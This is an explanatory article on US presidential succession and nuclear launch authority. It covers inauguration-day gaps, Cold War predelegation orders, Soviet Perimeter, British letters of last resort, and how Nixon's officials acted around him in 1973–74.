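An outgoing president's term ends at noon on 20 January even if nobody is ready to take over, and launch authority ends with it. In 2021 the outgoing president's nuclear codes reportedly expired at the same moment. The Twentieth Amendment, ratified in 1933, covers some of the ways a handover could fail. If the president-elect has died, the vice president-elect becomes president. If the country has not chosen a president by then, or the president-elect has not qualified, the vice president-elect acts as president until a president has qualified.

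A disputed election could easily leave both offices undecided. The amendment leaves that case to Congress, which covered it in the 1947 Act by adding "failure to qualify" to the reasons for succession. The speaker would resign from the House and act as president, but only until a president or vice president qualified, which might happen the next day.

If the House was also deadlocked over its speaker, the president pro tempore would be next. If neither leader wanted to give up a seat in Congress for a temporary job, the line would pass to the cabinet at a time when acting secretaries, whose place in the line is disputed, run most departments. Outgoing secretaries usually resign just before the inauguration, and the Senate needs at least a few hours to confirm their replacements. In 1989 it did not take up the nominations until six days after the inauguration.

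No inauguration has yet passed without a president, although the dispute over the 1876 election ended only two days before the inauguration. In a worse scenario from Washington Monthly, the apparent winners are dead, the result is still in court and the speaker belongs to the party that narrowly lost. *A Distinct System for Presidential Succession on Inauguration Day* (Foley, 2024) introduces an article in which Kalt proposes a separate succession system for that day. Kalt starts from the point that present law uses the same line of succession for every situation.

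### Two callers in one night

Suppose an explosion in Washington at 8 p.m. kills the president, the vice president, the speaker and the president pro tempore while the secretary of state is in Chicago.

The secretary is now next in line, but the National Military Command Center may not yet know who has died. By 9 p.m. officials have confirmed the deaths. The secretary takes the oath in front of a judge, thereby resigning as secretary of state, and becomes acting president with launch authority. The vice president's backup satchel was probably lost in the explosion, but in this scenario the command center has found a way to issue the secretary working codes by 10 p.m.

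At 2 a.m. the surviving members of the House meet on a military base and elect a speaker. Launch authority does not transfer yet, because the new speaker cannot act as president while still in Congress. At 2:30 the speaker resigns in writing, takes the oath and calls the command center. Under the act as written, the speaker is now acting president and the former secretary of state holds no office.

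At 2:40 the former secretary also calls and reads out a valid code. The secretary's lawyers have advised that a speaker is not an "officer" and that the displacement clause is unconstitutional. They also doubt that enough members were present to elect a speaker. House precedent defines a quorum as a majority of living, sworn-in members, and a later rule lets the House leave those too badly hurt to attend out of the count. A handful of members could therefore act as the House, but many constitutional scholars doubt that this is lawful.

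At 2:45 satellites detect a missile launch. The secretary can pass authentication but probably has no legal right to give the order, while the speaker probably has that right but can't pass authentication. If the House vote was valid, the officers should take the speaker's order, since an act of Congress stands until a court overturns it, but they can't check the vote in time. They might well keep listening to the secretary, whom they have been dealing with since 10 p.m. and whose code still works. The simplest solution would have been for the secretary to concede at 2:31.

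### Warnings and proposals

Baker, a Washington lawyer, told two Senate committees in September 2003 that the Cold War had left the country with redundant and fairly reliable means of keeping military command going, but that the law on who would be in command was most likely to fail when a quick decision mattered most. He called the 1947 Act perhaps the most poorly designed statute in the US Code. The example above supports his point, since good communications would only ensure that both claimants got through.

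Baker's example was 11 September 2001, when Secretary of State Colin Powell was abroad. Baker supposed that attacks on Washington had killed everyone ahead of Powell in the line of succession. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill would have had to decide at once whether being overseas made Powell "unable" to serve, because nobody would be in charge while he hesitated. If O'Neill took over, Powell could not displace him on coming home, but could claim that he had been able to serve all along and that O'Neill had usurped the office.

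Baker noted that the military appeared to have closed one such gap since the attacks by giving senior commanders standing permission to shoot down hijacked airliners. Nuclear predelegation works in much the same way, reducing the need for a president to give the order without speeding up the succession.

The Continuity of Government Commission's 2009 report opens with a scenario in which an airliner hits the Capitol during the State of the Union address. The secretary of agriculture has stayed away, as one cabinet member customarily does. At 9:45 p.m. the military tells him that it cannot reach anyone else in the line of succession, and officers press him to take the oath of office. He waits until 11 p.m. in case someone ahead of him is alive.

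Rescuers find the speaker, who is injured but able to talk, and at noon the next day the speaker displaces the secretary of agriculture as acting president. The president regains consciousness two days later and soon reclaims office. The speaker doubts that the president is well enough but has no clear way to object, because the Section 4 procedure requires a vice president. The president then falls into a coma. The speaker and the secretary of agriculture have both resigned their posts and cannot return, so an under secretary of state takes over as acting secretary. State governors appoint new senators, and the Senate's new president pro tempore displaces the under secretary. Five people have exercised the president's powers in about a week, with gaps in between.

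The commission mainly recommended removing congressional leaders from the line, which would end both the dispute over whether they are "officers" and their power to displace a cabinet member acting as president. If Congress would not go that far, the commission wanted it at least to abolish displacement. The only cabinet members it would have kept were the secretaries of state and defense, the attorney general and the treasury secretary, in that order, and it would have excluded acting secretaries. Four or five new officials living outside Washington would come next, perhaps former presidents or serving governors, and they would receive regular national security briefings. The commission also proposed a special election within five months if both top offices fell vacant in the first half of a term. It suggested that outgoing presidents submit some of their successors' cabinet nominees early,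 so that the Senate could confirm them before noon on Inauguration Day.

Baker agreed with much of this but would have let O'Neill take over without resigning, then hand power to Powell when Powell returned. That removes the reason to hesitate but adds another transfer of launch authority during the crisis. The extra transfer seems acceptable when the two secretaries agree on who ranks higher, but not when Powell's claim to have recovered is in dispute.

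The American Enterprise Institute, the think tank behind the later proposals, reconvened the commission in the early 2020s. According to Election Law Blog, the new panel again recommended removing congressional leaders from the line of succession, this time in favor of the cabinet alone. The Fordham Law School Rule of Law Clinic (2022) proposed its own reforms for succession before and after an inauguration. *Why Strict Cabinet Succession Is Always Bad Policy* (Tillman, 2020) rejects a cabinet-only line outright. Goldstein thinks the 1947 Act needs review but warns that a cabinet-only line would bring its own problems, particularly before an inauguration. Goldstein also recalls that Bayh included cabinet succession in his draft of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment but dropped it to save the rest.

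Congress enacted none of the first commission's recommendations and paid little attention to the second's, according to Ripon Forum. Congress last amended the act in 2006, when it added the secretary of homeland security, more than three years after creating the department. USAGov's *Order of presidential succession* still gave the same order in March 2026. The president pro tempore is still third in line, after the vice president and the speaker of the House. Senator Chuck Grassley has said he would have been up to the job, but Marshall and Ornstein write in *Our Perilous Succession Process* that anyone watching the Senate would be less confident.

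## Nuclear orders written in case the leader dies, from 1957 to 2026

The succession laws can leave nobody able to order a launch for minutes or hours after a president's death. Several leaders have tried to cover that gap by writing orders in advance. US presidents from Dwight Eisenhower onward gave senior commanders secret permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. British prime ministers leave sealed letters aboard the country's nuclear-armed submarines. In July 2026 Donald Trump suggested that he had left orders for a missile strike on Iran if it assassinated him.

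The leader who wrote such an order may not be there to judge whether the emergency is the one it was meant for, so someone else has to decide. A surviving successor may not want to follow it.

| Arrangement | What triggers the order | Who verifies it | Whether a living successor can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US standing orders of the 1960s | An attack while the president is dead or out of reach | The senior commander who holds the instructions | Yes, on reaching the commander before launch |
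| Perimeter | Advance permission from the leadership, then nuclear explosions and loss of contact | Officers in a reserve command post, or possibly sensors alone | Yes, if contact returns before the launch order goes out |
| British letters | Loss of contact and signs that Britain has been devastated | The submarine's commander | Yes, if the successor can reach the submarine |
| Trump's statement on Iran | An Iranian assassination or attempt | Trump named nobody | Yes, once the vice president has the president's powers |

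### Advance permission for US commanders

In April 1956, according to Knight-Boyle, Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. The country had almost no early warning and no quick way to send a president's orders to the forces, so a commander who waited for permission might lose the weapons before it arrived. In May 1957 he approved broader guidelines, and officials spent the next two years turning them into instructions for senior commanders.

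*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower supervised the drafting closely. At a meeting in June 1958, he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had not shown them to anyone else.

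The instructions described which attacks could justify using nuclear weapons, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on US forces abroad. The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president "or other person empowered to act in his stead". A living successor could therefore take over the decision, but the commander would first have to know who the successor was.

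In September 1964, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy summarized the rules for President Lyndon Johnson in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (Bundy, 1964), which listed four situations. Two were defensive. To stop an air or space attack on the United States or an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could fire at military targets in the air or at sea without calling the president, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the country or responding to a major assault on US forces overseas, commanders had to make every effort to reach the president. If they failed, they could attack the Soviet Union after a nuclear attack on the country, but only the hostile forces after an assault overseas.

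The orders to Strategic Air Command, which the State Department later published in censored form as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, also required commanders to authenticate a nuclear attack by procedures that the president had approved. The test for the president's absence was looser. The defense secretary or a top commander could order retaliation if they could not communicate with the president or his successors, according to the National Security Archive, so a healthy president whose communications had failed would have counted as absent.

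A successor who made contact late might still have stopped some of the weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires the commander to warn the crews of manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

Even the White House could be wrong about who the successor was. On 4 March 1964 Johnson met the Joint Chiefs to discuss the instructions. According to a military aide's notes, the vice president would be in charge if commanders could not reach the president. If there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands", meaning Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The vice presidency was vacant, because Johnson had left it to become president when John F. Kennedy died. Under the 1947 Act, the speaker of the House was next in line. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event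 President Killed*, thinks the officials were relying on the National Command Authority, the Pentagon term that pairs the president with the defense secretary. If an attack had killed Johnson that spring, commanders might well have obeyed McNamara even though launch authority belonged to the speaker.

The arrangement was secret, so few people outside the government could have pointed out the mistake. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, raised predelegation during the 1964 campaign, Johnson replied in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him to admit that instructions existed for some very specialized contingencies, but Johnson never corrected the record, according to the National Security Archive.

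### Furtherance and the "full nuclear response"

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. Knight-Boyle uses the name for the orders from 1957 onward, but Burr is unsure when officials adopted it. On 14 October 1968, between discussions of the Vietnam War, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford asked Johnson to change the instructions.

Clifford explained that the orders were meant to preserve the chain of command if the president died in an attack or could not be found. If an attack came in those circumstances, the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied even if one of the two countries had taken no part, or if the attack was accidental or used only conventional weapons.

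Burr calls this response automatic, which is fair in that the orders fixed its size and targets in advance. But a commander still had to conclude that an attack was under way and that the president was out of reach. The president's death alone did not meet these conditions. Eisenhower's instructions were in force when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, but they did not apply because nobody had attacked the country or its forces.

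The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record three changes to the orders. First, commanders could now strike the Soviet Union or China instead of both, and could order a limited response, since an attack might be small or accidental. Second, they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Third, they would receive a second document, a reference guide to nuclear agreements with allied countries. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told Johnson the change was essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

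The danger was losing the one person who could choose a smaller response. Since the early 1960s, the main war plan had let a president spare individual countries, including China, but the commanders standing in for a missing president apparently had no instruction to do the same. If an accidental explosion killed the president, the resulting war could have been much larger than if the president had survived and been able to ask questions.

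Burr finds it unclear why this took until 1968 to fix, especially as McNamara had spent years arguing for more flexible nuclear plans. The records are also hard to reconcile. In Bundy's summary, the orders named only the Soviet Union as a target for retaliation and barred commanders from hitting Soviet territory after an assault on US forces overseas. Bundy may have simplified the orders, or they may have changed between 1964 and 1968, but most of the text is still secret.

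The revised orders also set out how "personal authority" to carry out Furtherance would pass to someone else if any of the four commanders with the largest nuclear responsibilities were lost. This created a second line of succession, made up of military officers and unknown to the public.

Predelegation seems to have shrunk as communications improved. Knight-Boyle reports that the last formal authority, which let the head of North American air defense use low-yield nuclear weapons under severe restrictions, ended in 1992. Submarine crews could still technically launch without outside codes until 1997. General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that the risks of predelegation outweighed its benefits. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether some form of it survived. Kehler was in a position to know, but Johnson's denial in 1964 is a reason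 not to treat official silence as proof that predelegation ended.

### Perimeter: what people do and what machines do

Soviet planners also feared a strike that would destroy the leadership before it could respond. Their solution used more machinery than the American one, but it began with a decision by living leaders.

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the steps that would make a launch possible. When the early-warning system signaled an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central headquarters, would set up a conference call with the top leaders, thought to have included the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which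 switched on the channels for a launch order. Podvig considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone.

The preliminary command did not launch any weapons, so leaders could issue it while still unsure about the warning. They would then wait for proof, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and could still choose not to respond. But the command also gave at least one reserve command post permission to order a launch on its own. The post first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

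Perimeter, strictly speaking, is one of the communication systems that would carry the resulting order. It uses command missiles with radio equipment in place of warheads. They fly across the country and broadcast the order to the surviving missiles, and those in silos then launch without any action by their crews. US intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that a rocket fired from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

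So the last stage worked without people. The dispute is about the stage before it, in the reserve command post. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, wrote in 1993 that a small team was needed for certain mechanical tasks and that everything else was "totally automated". His source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Yarynich later made clear that people in the protected post still took the final decision.

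The best documentary evidence supports Yarynich, at least for the 1980s. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw the arms industry for the party's Central Committee, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. He would hardly have complained if the system had already been running. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the adversary, because a secret system could not deter an attack on the leadership.

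Former Soviet officials gave different accounts of the automatic trigger when a Pentagon contractor interviewed them for a study completed in 1995. General Andrian Danilevich said the military had explored sensors that would fire the command missiles on detecting light, seismic shock or radiation, but had stopped the work because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the trigger was in place, for use only in a crisis (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

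Podvig's position has shifted a little. On his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), he wrote that the Soviet Union never built an automatic system and that Perimeter had no automatic response. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, September 2026), he accepted that the technical capability for automatic operation existed in the 1980s but held that the Soviet Union did not use it. The two statements are compatible if the automatic mode existed but was never turned on, although the earlier one was worded more strongly.

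Podvig was responding to new reporting. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to describe a large upgrade between 2018 and 2024 of a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals, including the purchase of more than 600 kilometers of electric cable. Podvig agrees that the upgrade was significant but rejects the word "reactivated", because a chronology of the bunker shows that it never closed. The more important new evidence is a written statement by Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the modernization, that the system can now operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky interprets this to mean that a person makes the final decision in the automated mode, while in the automatic mode the sequence can run to a launch once leaders have activated it and the conditions are met.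 Khalin's statement is evidence that the automatic mode exists, but not that Russia would use it.

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether the bunker relies on an officer or an automatic circuit, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little that a circuit wouldn't. He worries more about automating the earlier stage, when people assess the warning and decide whether to send the preliminary command.

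But officers do not always act on the signals they receive. Yarynich described how the missile forces' command center once sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division carried out the procedure, and the others recognized the error. An officer in the bunker might show similar judgment if a surviving minister got through on a bad line and claimed to be in charge. A sensor that checks only whether the line is working could not be used to assess that claim. In either mode, a successor who was alive but cut off would count as lost, and would have to restore contact before the order went out. After that, no crew at the silos could act on a cancellation.

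### Britain's sealed letters and unnamed deputies

Britain has four nuclear-armed submarines and always keeps at least one at sea. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine, and the navy locks them in safes on board. These "letters of last resort" tell the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgment and joining an allied navy. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

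The submarine's commander opens the letter after a long silence from Britain, together with evidence that the country has been devastated. The commander has to establish this from under the sea, and according to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The commander can act on the letter because British submarines, unlike American ones since 1997, do not need an unlocking code from shore.

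The prime minister privately nominates deputies who can take a nuclear decision if the prime minister is dead or unconscious but the rest of the government is working normally. A letter is no use in that situation. Britain needs this arrangement because it has no automatic line of succession. The monarch appoints a new prime minister, and a deputy prime minister has no right to the job. The nominated deputies need not be the most senior ministers, and the government does not publish their names.

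This secrecy drew attention after Boris Johnson went into the hospital with Covid-19 on 5 April 2020. He was moved to intensive care the next evening and stayed there for three nights. He asked Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, to deputize for him where necessary. When the BBC asked another minister, Michael Gove, whether Raab now had control of nuclear weapons, Gove said that well-developed protocols were in place but that he could not discuss national security. The government did not say whether Raab was one of the nominated deputies.

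That silence is defensible, since an enemy who knew the deputies' names could try to kill them too. But it also meant that nobody outside a small circle could tell whether authority had moved. Johnson was conscious when he entered intensive care and did not go on a ventilator, so he may have kept the authority to order a launch throughout. The government did not explain who would judge whether a conscious but very sick prime minister was still fit to make that decision. The submarine's crew would have had to trust whatever order came through the normal channel.

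A surviving deputy or a new prime minister can overrule a letter by contacting the submarine, because the letter applies only when nobody can make contact. If contact fails, the old letter presumably stands. A submarine that left port before a change of prime minister would still carry the predecessor's letter, so its commander could follow instructions from someone who had lost an election weeks earlier.

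### Trump's statement on Iran

On 11 July 2026 Trump posted that 1,000 missiles were "Locked and Loaded" and aimed at Iran, to be fired if the Iranian government carried out, or tried to carry out, its threats to assassinate him. He said thousands more would follow. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since late February, when their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son and successor had promised revenge. Trump did not mention nuclear weapons, and US forces had already fired missiles at Iran many times during the war.

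AP's *JD Vance would have final say on US response to Iran* explained that the government cannot retaliate automatically when a president dies. Vice President JD Vance would immediately become commander in chief. He could order the strike Trump wanted, choose a different response or do nothing.

Garrett Graff, who has written a history of US plans for surviving a nuclear war, told AP that there was "a lot of reason to doubt the legality of such standing orders". Nuclear launch authority would pass immediately to the vice president or another successor, who would have to decide whether to go ahead. Graff thought it would make more sense, and be entirely legal, for Trump to tell Vance what he wanted done. Vance could still refuse after Trump's death.

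Graff's objection is strongest for nuclear weapons, because only the current president has the authority to order their use. It is weaker for the conventional missiles that Trump seemed to have in mind. Ordinary military orders remain in force when a president dies, and the forces normally follow them until the new president changes them. An order to strike Iran might therefore still be in force for the first few minutes of a Vance presidency. But commanders would almost certainly call Vance before starting a major attack, and he could cancel it then.

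The trigger would be harder to verify than in older arrangements such as Furtherance, which required an attack that commanders could authenticate. Officials can usually confirm a president's death quickly, but finding out whether Iran's government ordered the killing could take weeks. Trump did not say who would decide that Iran was responsible, and the White House did not immediately answer questions about what would happen to his orders after his death.

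The threat also covered a failed assassination attempt. If a gunman left Trump alive but unconscious, the standing order would still be a living president's order, and Vance could not legally cancel it until he and the cabinet had invoked Section 4 of the 25th Amendment.

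## Officials who checked or bypassed Nixon in 1973 and 1974

Richard Nixon was undoubtedly president until he resigned on 9 August 1974, and he alone could order a nuclear launch. But in his last year, people who would have had to pass on or carry out such an order began to doubt that he was fit to give one. The Watergate scandal, over a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters and the White House's cover-up of it, was destroying his presidency, and he was reportedly drinking heavily. One night his advisers put nuclear forces on alert while he slept. A missile officer in training lost his career after asking what would stop an unlawful launch order. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later said he had told the military not to act on certain orders from the White House.

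### The alert of 24 October 1973

In October 1973 Israel was fighting Egypt and Syria, and by the 24th the Israeli army had almost surrounded an Egyptian force despite a cease-fire. At 9:35 that evening the Soviet ambassador read Henry Kissinger a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Kissinger was both secretary of state and national security adviser. In the letter, Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the cease-fire together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone.

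Four days earlier, Nixon had forced out the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and Democrats in Congress were calling for Nixon's impeachment. The Pentagon's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* (OSD Historical Office), says Nixon called Kissinger earlier that evening and said his enemies wanted to kill him and "I may physically die."

Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president. Haig said no. When they spoke again at 10:20, Kissinger still had not told Nixon. He said Nixon "would just start charging around". Haig insisted that Nixon had to be part of everything, but ignored a second question about waking him. He asked Kissinger to move the planned meeting from the State Department to the White House. According to the official history, Kissinger could act there as national security adviser and so more plausibly on the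 president's behalf.

The meeting began at about 10:40. Kissinger and Schlesinger were there with Admiral Thomas Moorer (the chairman of the Joint Chiefs), the CIA director and a few others. None of them held elected office. Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned two weeks before, and Congress had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford as his replacement.

At 11:41 p.m. Moorer sent the order raising US forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. Strategic Air Command readied more than a thousand aircraft. The group also recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam, moved aircraft carriers and alerted an airborne division. Its reply to Brezhnev, which went out in Nixon's name at 5:40 a.m., warned of "incalculable consequences". Haig told Nixon about the night's events later that morning. Kissinger briefed Nixon at 8, and Nixon approved what the group had done.

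### What Nixon knew that night

The people involved left several accounts of Nixon's part.

| Account | Date | Nixon's part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kissinger, on the phone to Haig | 10:20 that night | Kissinger had not spoken to him about the letter |
| Schlesinger, to reporters | 26 October 1973 | He was "in complete command" throughout |
| Nixon, to reporters | 26 October 1973 | He ordered the alert shortly after midnight |
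| Nixon's memoirs | 1978 | He told Haig to hold the meeting and wanted action, "even the shock of a military alert" |
| Haig's memoirs | 1992 | He left the meeting to Haig and did not specifically order an alert |
| Schlesinger, in an interview | 2007 | Haig went back and forth, reporting what he had agreed to |

The phone transcript is the best evidence, because Kissinger had no reason to mislead Haig about whether he had spoken to Nixon. The timing in Nixon's statement to reporters is doubtful, because Moorer had sent the order before midnight. The Nixon Foundation (2014) still credits Nixon with raising the alert and quotes his memoirs in support.

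Haig's memoirs are weak evidence. In them he claims he learned of Nixon's secret taping system in July 1973, but *Secret Coup in the White House* (Locker 2026) shows that Nixon told him in May, in a conversation the system recorded. Locker believes Haig forced Nixon out of office and is hardly neutral, but the recording is hard to explain away. Schlesinger remembered Haig going back and forth, but the official history suggests that either Haig was acting for the others' benefit or Schlesinger misremembered.

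Nixon may have given Haig some general approval beforehand, but he probably did not approve DEFCON 3 before Moorer ordered it. Even Haig, who says he consulted Nixon, does not claim that Nixon approved it before the order.

Nobody at the meeting claimed launch authority, but the alert brought forces closer to a launch when the only person who could order one was, in his advisers' view, too distraught to wake. If the Soviet Union had attacked, the National Military Command Center would have had to put Nixon on the line within minutes. Nobody could have used Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment to replace him, because there was no vice president. If he had died, launch authority would have passed to the speaker of the House, a Democrat who was not at the meeting.

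Nixon might also have decided differently. Records posted by the National Security Archive show that Kissinger had recently refused Nixon's instruction to seek a joint US-Soviet arrangement for enforcing a peace settlement. In his letter, Brezhnev proposed something similar for the cease-fire. Nixon had also been able to make decisions earlier that month. On 14 October he overruled Kissinger, who wanted to wind down a military airlift of supplies to Israel.

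Brezhnev had added the threat to act alone as a bluff, and he believed Nixon himself had decided on the alert. When colleagues wanted to mobilize Soviet forces, he refused, saying, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first."

### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to become a missile launch officer. He was satisfied with the checks on launch crews, but when his class discussed a pre-emptive strike, he noticed that the course did not cover checks on the president. He asked the instructor about this after class, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

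People usually quote Hering as asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The letter he read aloud in *Nukes* (2017), an episode of the radio program Radiolab, is more legal in tone. In it, he wrote that he feared having to launch because of "an invalid, unlawful order". He also objected to placing blind faith in one man's judgment, which health, personality and politics might affect.

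The Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile launch training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he did not have a "need to know" how the system checked a president. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he answered, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being."

Hering told Radiolab that he then asked for a different job. Instead the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, stopped him flying and took away his top secret clearance. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge, and the Air Force made him retire in 1975 after he exhausted his appeals. He became a long-haul truck driver and later a counselor.

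In a different account of the case, General Russell Dougherty, a head of Strategic Air Command, wrote that Hering had repeatedly promised to turn the key but had always added a condition, such as being convinced that the launch was a moral necessity. Hering denied this and said he had never used those words. In his letter, he said he would have obeyed the order, but with "a conflict of conscience".

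If Dougherty was right, the Air Force had good reason not to put Hering in a launch post. Sonya McMullen, a former launch officer, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if an enemy doubts that the United States will respond. An underground crew also can't judge a president's state of mind. But that is a reason to put the check higher in the chain of command, and Hering had asked only whether one existed there.

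William Perry, defense secretary from 1994 to 1997, confirmed to Radiolab that a defense secretary could not stop a launch. McMullen and the historian Alex Wellerstein had both guessed that one might be able to.

### Schlesinger's instruction

According to Wellerstein, Nixon told two congressmen in the summer of 1974 that he could go into the next room, pick up a telephone, and in 20 minutes 60 million people would be dead. Slate sets the remark at a White House dinner party and gives the figures as 25 minutes and 70 million people. Nixon did have the power to order such an attack.

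About two weeks after Nixon resigned, newspapers claimed that Schlesinger had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him at once of any orders from the White House and to do nothing without his approval. The OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense* identifies the source as Schlesinger himself, speaking at a lunch with reporters. Ford, by then president, was appalled. He later wrote that to suggest commanders might take part in illegal action was "to stab our armed forces in the back".

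Schlesinger's accounts of the instruction vary. The writer Blaine Taylor quotes him as saying that in July 1974 he told General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that every White House order had to come to him "directly, immediately upon receipt". When Pentagon historians interviewed him in 1991, he said the instruction covered orders that came "other than through me", and that these were "not to be acted upon". In the first version, he could have been asking only to be informed, while in the second he was telling commanders to hold an order back.

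No written copy of Schlesinger's reported order has been found. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story rests entirely on his word, and describes the messages commanders did receive. On 8 August Brown advised them to be more vigilant but, puzzlingly, not to be too eager in doing so. The next day, two messages sent in Schlesinger's name passed on Ford's thanks to the armed forces and promised Ford their loyalty. Neither message included an instruction to refer orders to the secretary.

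The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records a memorandum from Ford to Schlesinger that day, which put into effect emergency procedures, first set up under Eisenhower, for using nuclear weapons. The lack of a similar paper from Schlesinger proves little, since a secretary hiding an instruction from the president would probably not have written it down.

The commanders' memories do not settle the matter either. Moorer, who had left the chairmanship by then, called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous". General Bruce Palmer, who ran the Readiness Command in Florida, found it unnecessary and insulting. Both were talking about the message of 9 August, not a private conversation with Brown in July. Brown later explained that a president could not get an order to the troops without the Pentagon's knowledge, because troop orders have to go through a command center. Taylor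 treats this remark as confirmation of such a conversation, but it describes the normal procedure and does not mention any instruction from Schlesinger.

Schlesinger probably said something to Brown, but his word alone does not establish exactly what, since he had assured reporters in October 1973 that Nixon was in complete command.

The evidence that Schlesinger meant nuclear orders is even weaker. The rumors of August 1974 were about troops, including a possible coup by airborne forces or Marines, and none of his quoted statements mentions nuclear weapons. The online magazine Coffee or Die repeats the popular version, in which commanders had to check any nuclear strike with Schlesinger or Kissinger, and people cited the episode as a precedent in January 2021. The magazine also quotes Garrett Graff's account that the satchel stayed at the White House when Nixon left by helicopter on 9 August.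 Nixon's resignation took effect late that morning, so until then he would still have had launch authority but not the satchel.

### Asking to be told, and blocking an order

A defense secretary can lawfully ask commanders to report unusual orders. For ordinary military orders, Schlesinger could also ask commanders to hold a request until someone checked it, because these orders normally pass from the president through the secretary to the commanders. Schlesinger said his reason was to protect the chain of command, and holding a request would have done that if a White House aide had phoned a base and asked for troops.

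Nuclear orders do not have to pass through the secretary of defense, at least under the procedures known today, so an instruction to hold every order that came "other than through me" could have stopped any nuclear order. Schlesinger had no such veto, because he was Nixon's subordinate and could not lawfully tell others to disobey a valid presidential order. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but worries about a president's drinking do not make all his future orders illegal.

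By August 1974, Ford and the cabinet, including Schlesinger, had a lawful way to take launch authority from Nixon under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, because Ford had become vice president the previous December. But Section 4 applies only when a president is unable to do the job, and a president who was distraught and drinking might still have been able to do it.

The October alert is the best argument that some precaution was sensible. Schlesinger later said he had helped raise the alert that night on Haig's word about what the president wanted. Locker writes that Haig decided whether to tell Nixon about many of the decisions made in Nixon's name. An order from "the White House" in August 1974 might not have been Nixon's, so asking commanders to check it with Schlesinger would have protected the president's authority. Brown's legal aide thought the danger was small, because commanders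 despised Haig and would not have obeyed extraordinary orders from him.

The case against Schlesinger is that he made himself the judge of the president's fitness. History News Network finds no evidence that Nixon or his staff ever considered using the military to stay in power, and says Nixon had accepted by the first week of August that he would resign. If Schlesinger's instruction covered nuclear orders, commanders would have had to reach him during a missile attack before obeying the president.

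Schlesinger's instruction to the military was prudent as a request for information, but it usurped the president's authority as a block on valid orders, and keeping it secret made that worse. When Attorney General Elliot Richardson refused to fire the Watergate prosecutor in October 1973, he told Nixon and resigned, and Nixon found another official to do it. Nixon could not have replaced Schlesinger in the same way, because he would have learned of the instruction only when the military failed to carry out his order.

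## The Reagan shooting of 30 March 1981 and Haig's claim to be in control

On the afternoon of 30 March 1981, Ronald Reagan was unconscious on an operating table, and the officials in the White House Situation Room knew it. Secretary of State Alexander Haig, who had been Nixon's chief of staff, said that he was in charge. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that he held command authority. Vice President George H. W. Bush was on a plane. Nobody had transferred Reagan's powers, so Reagan still held launch authority but could not use it.

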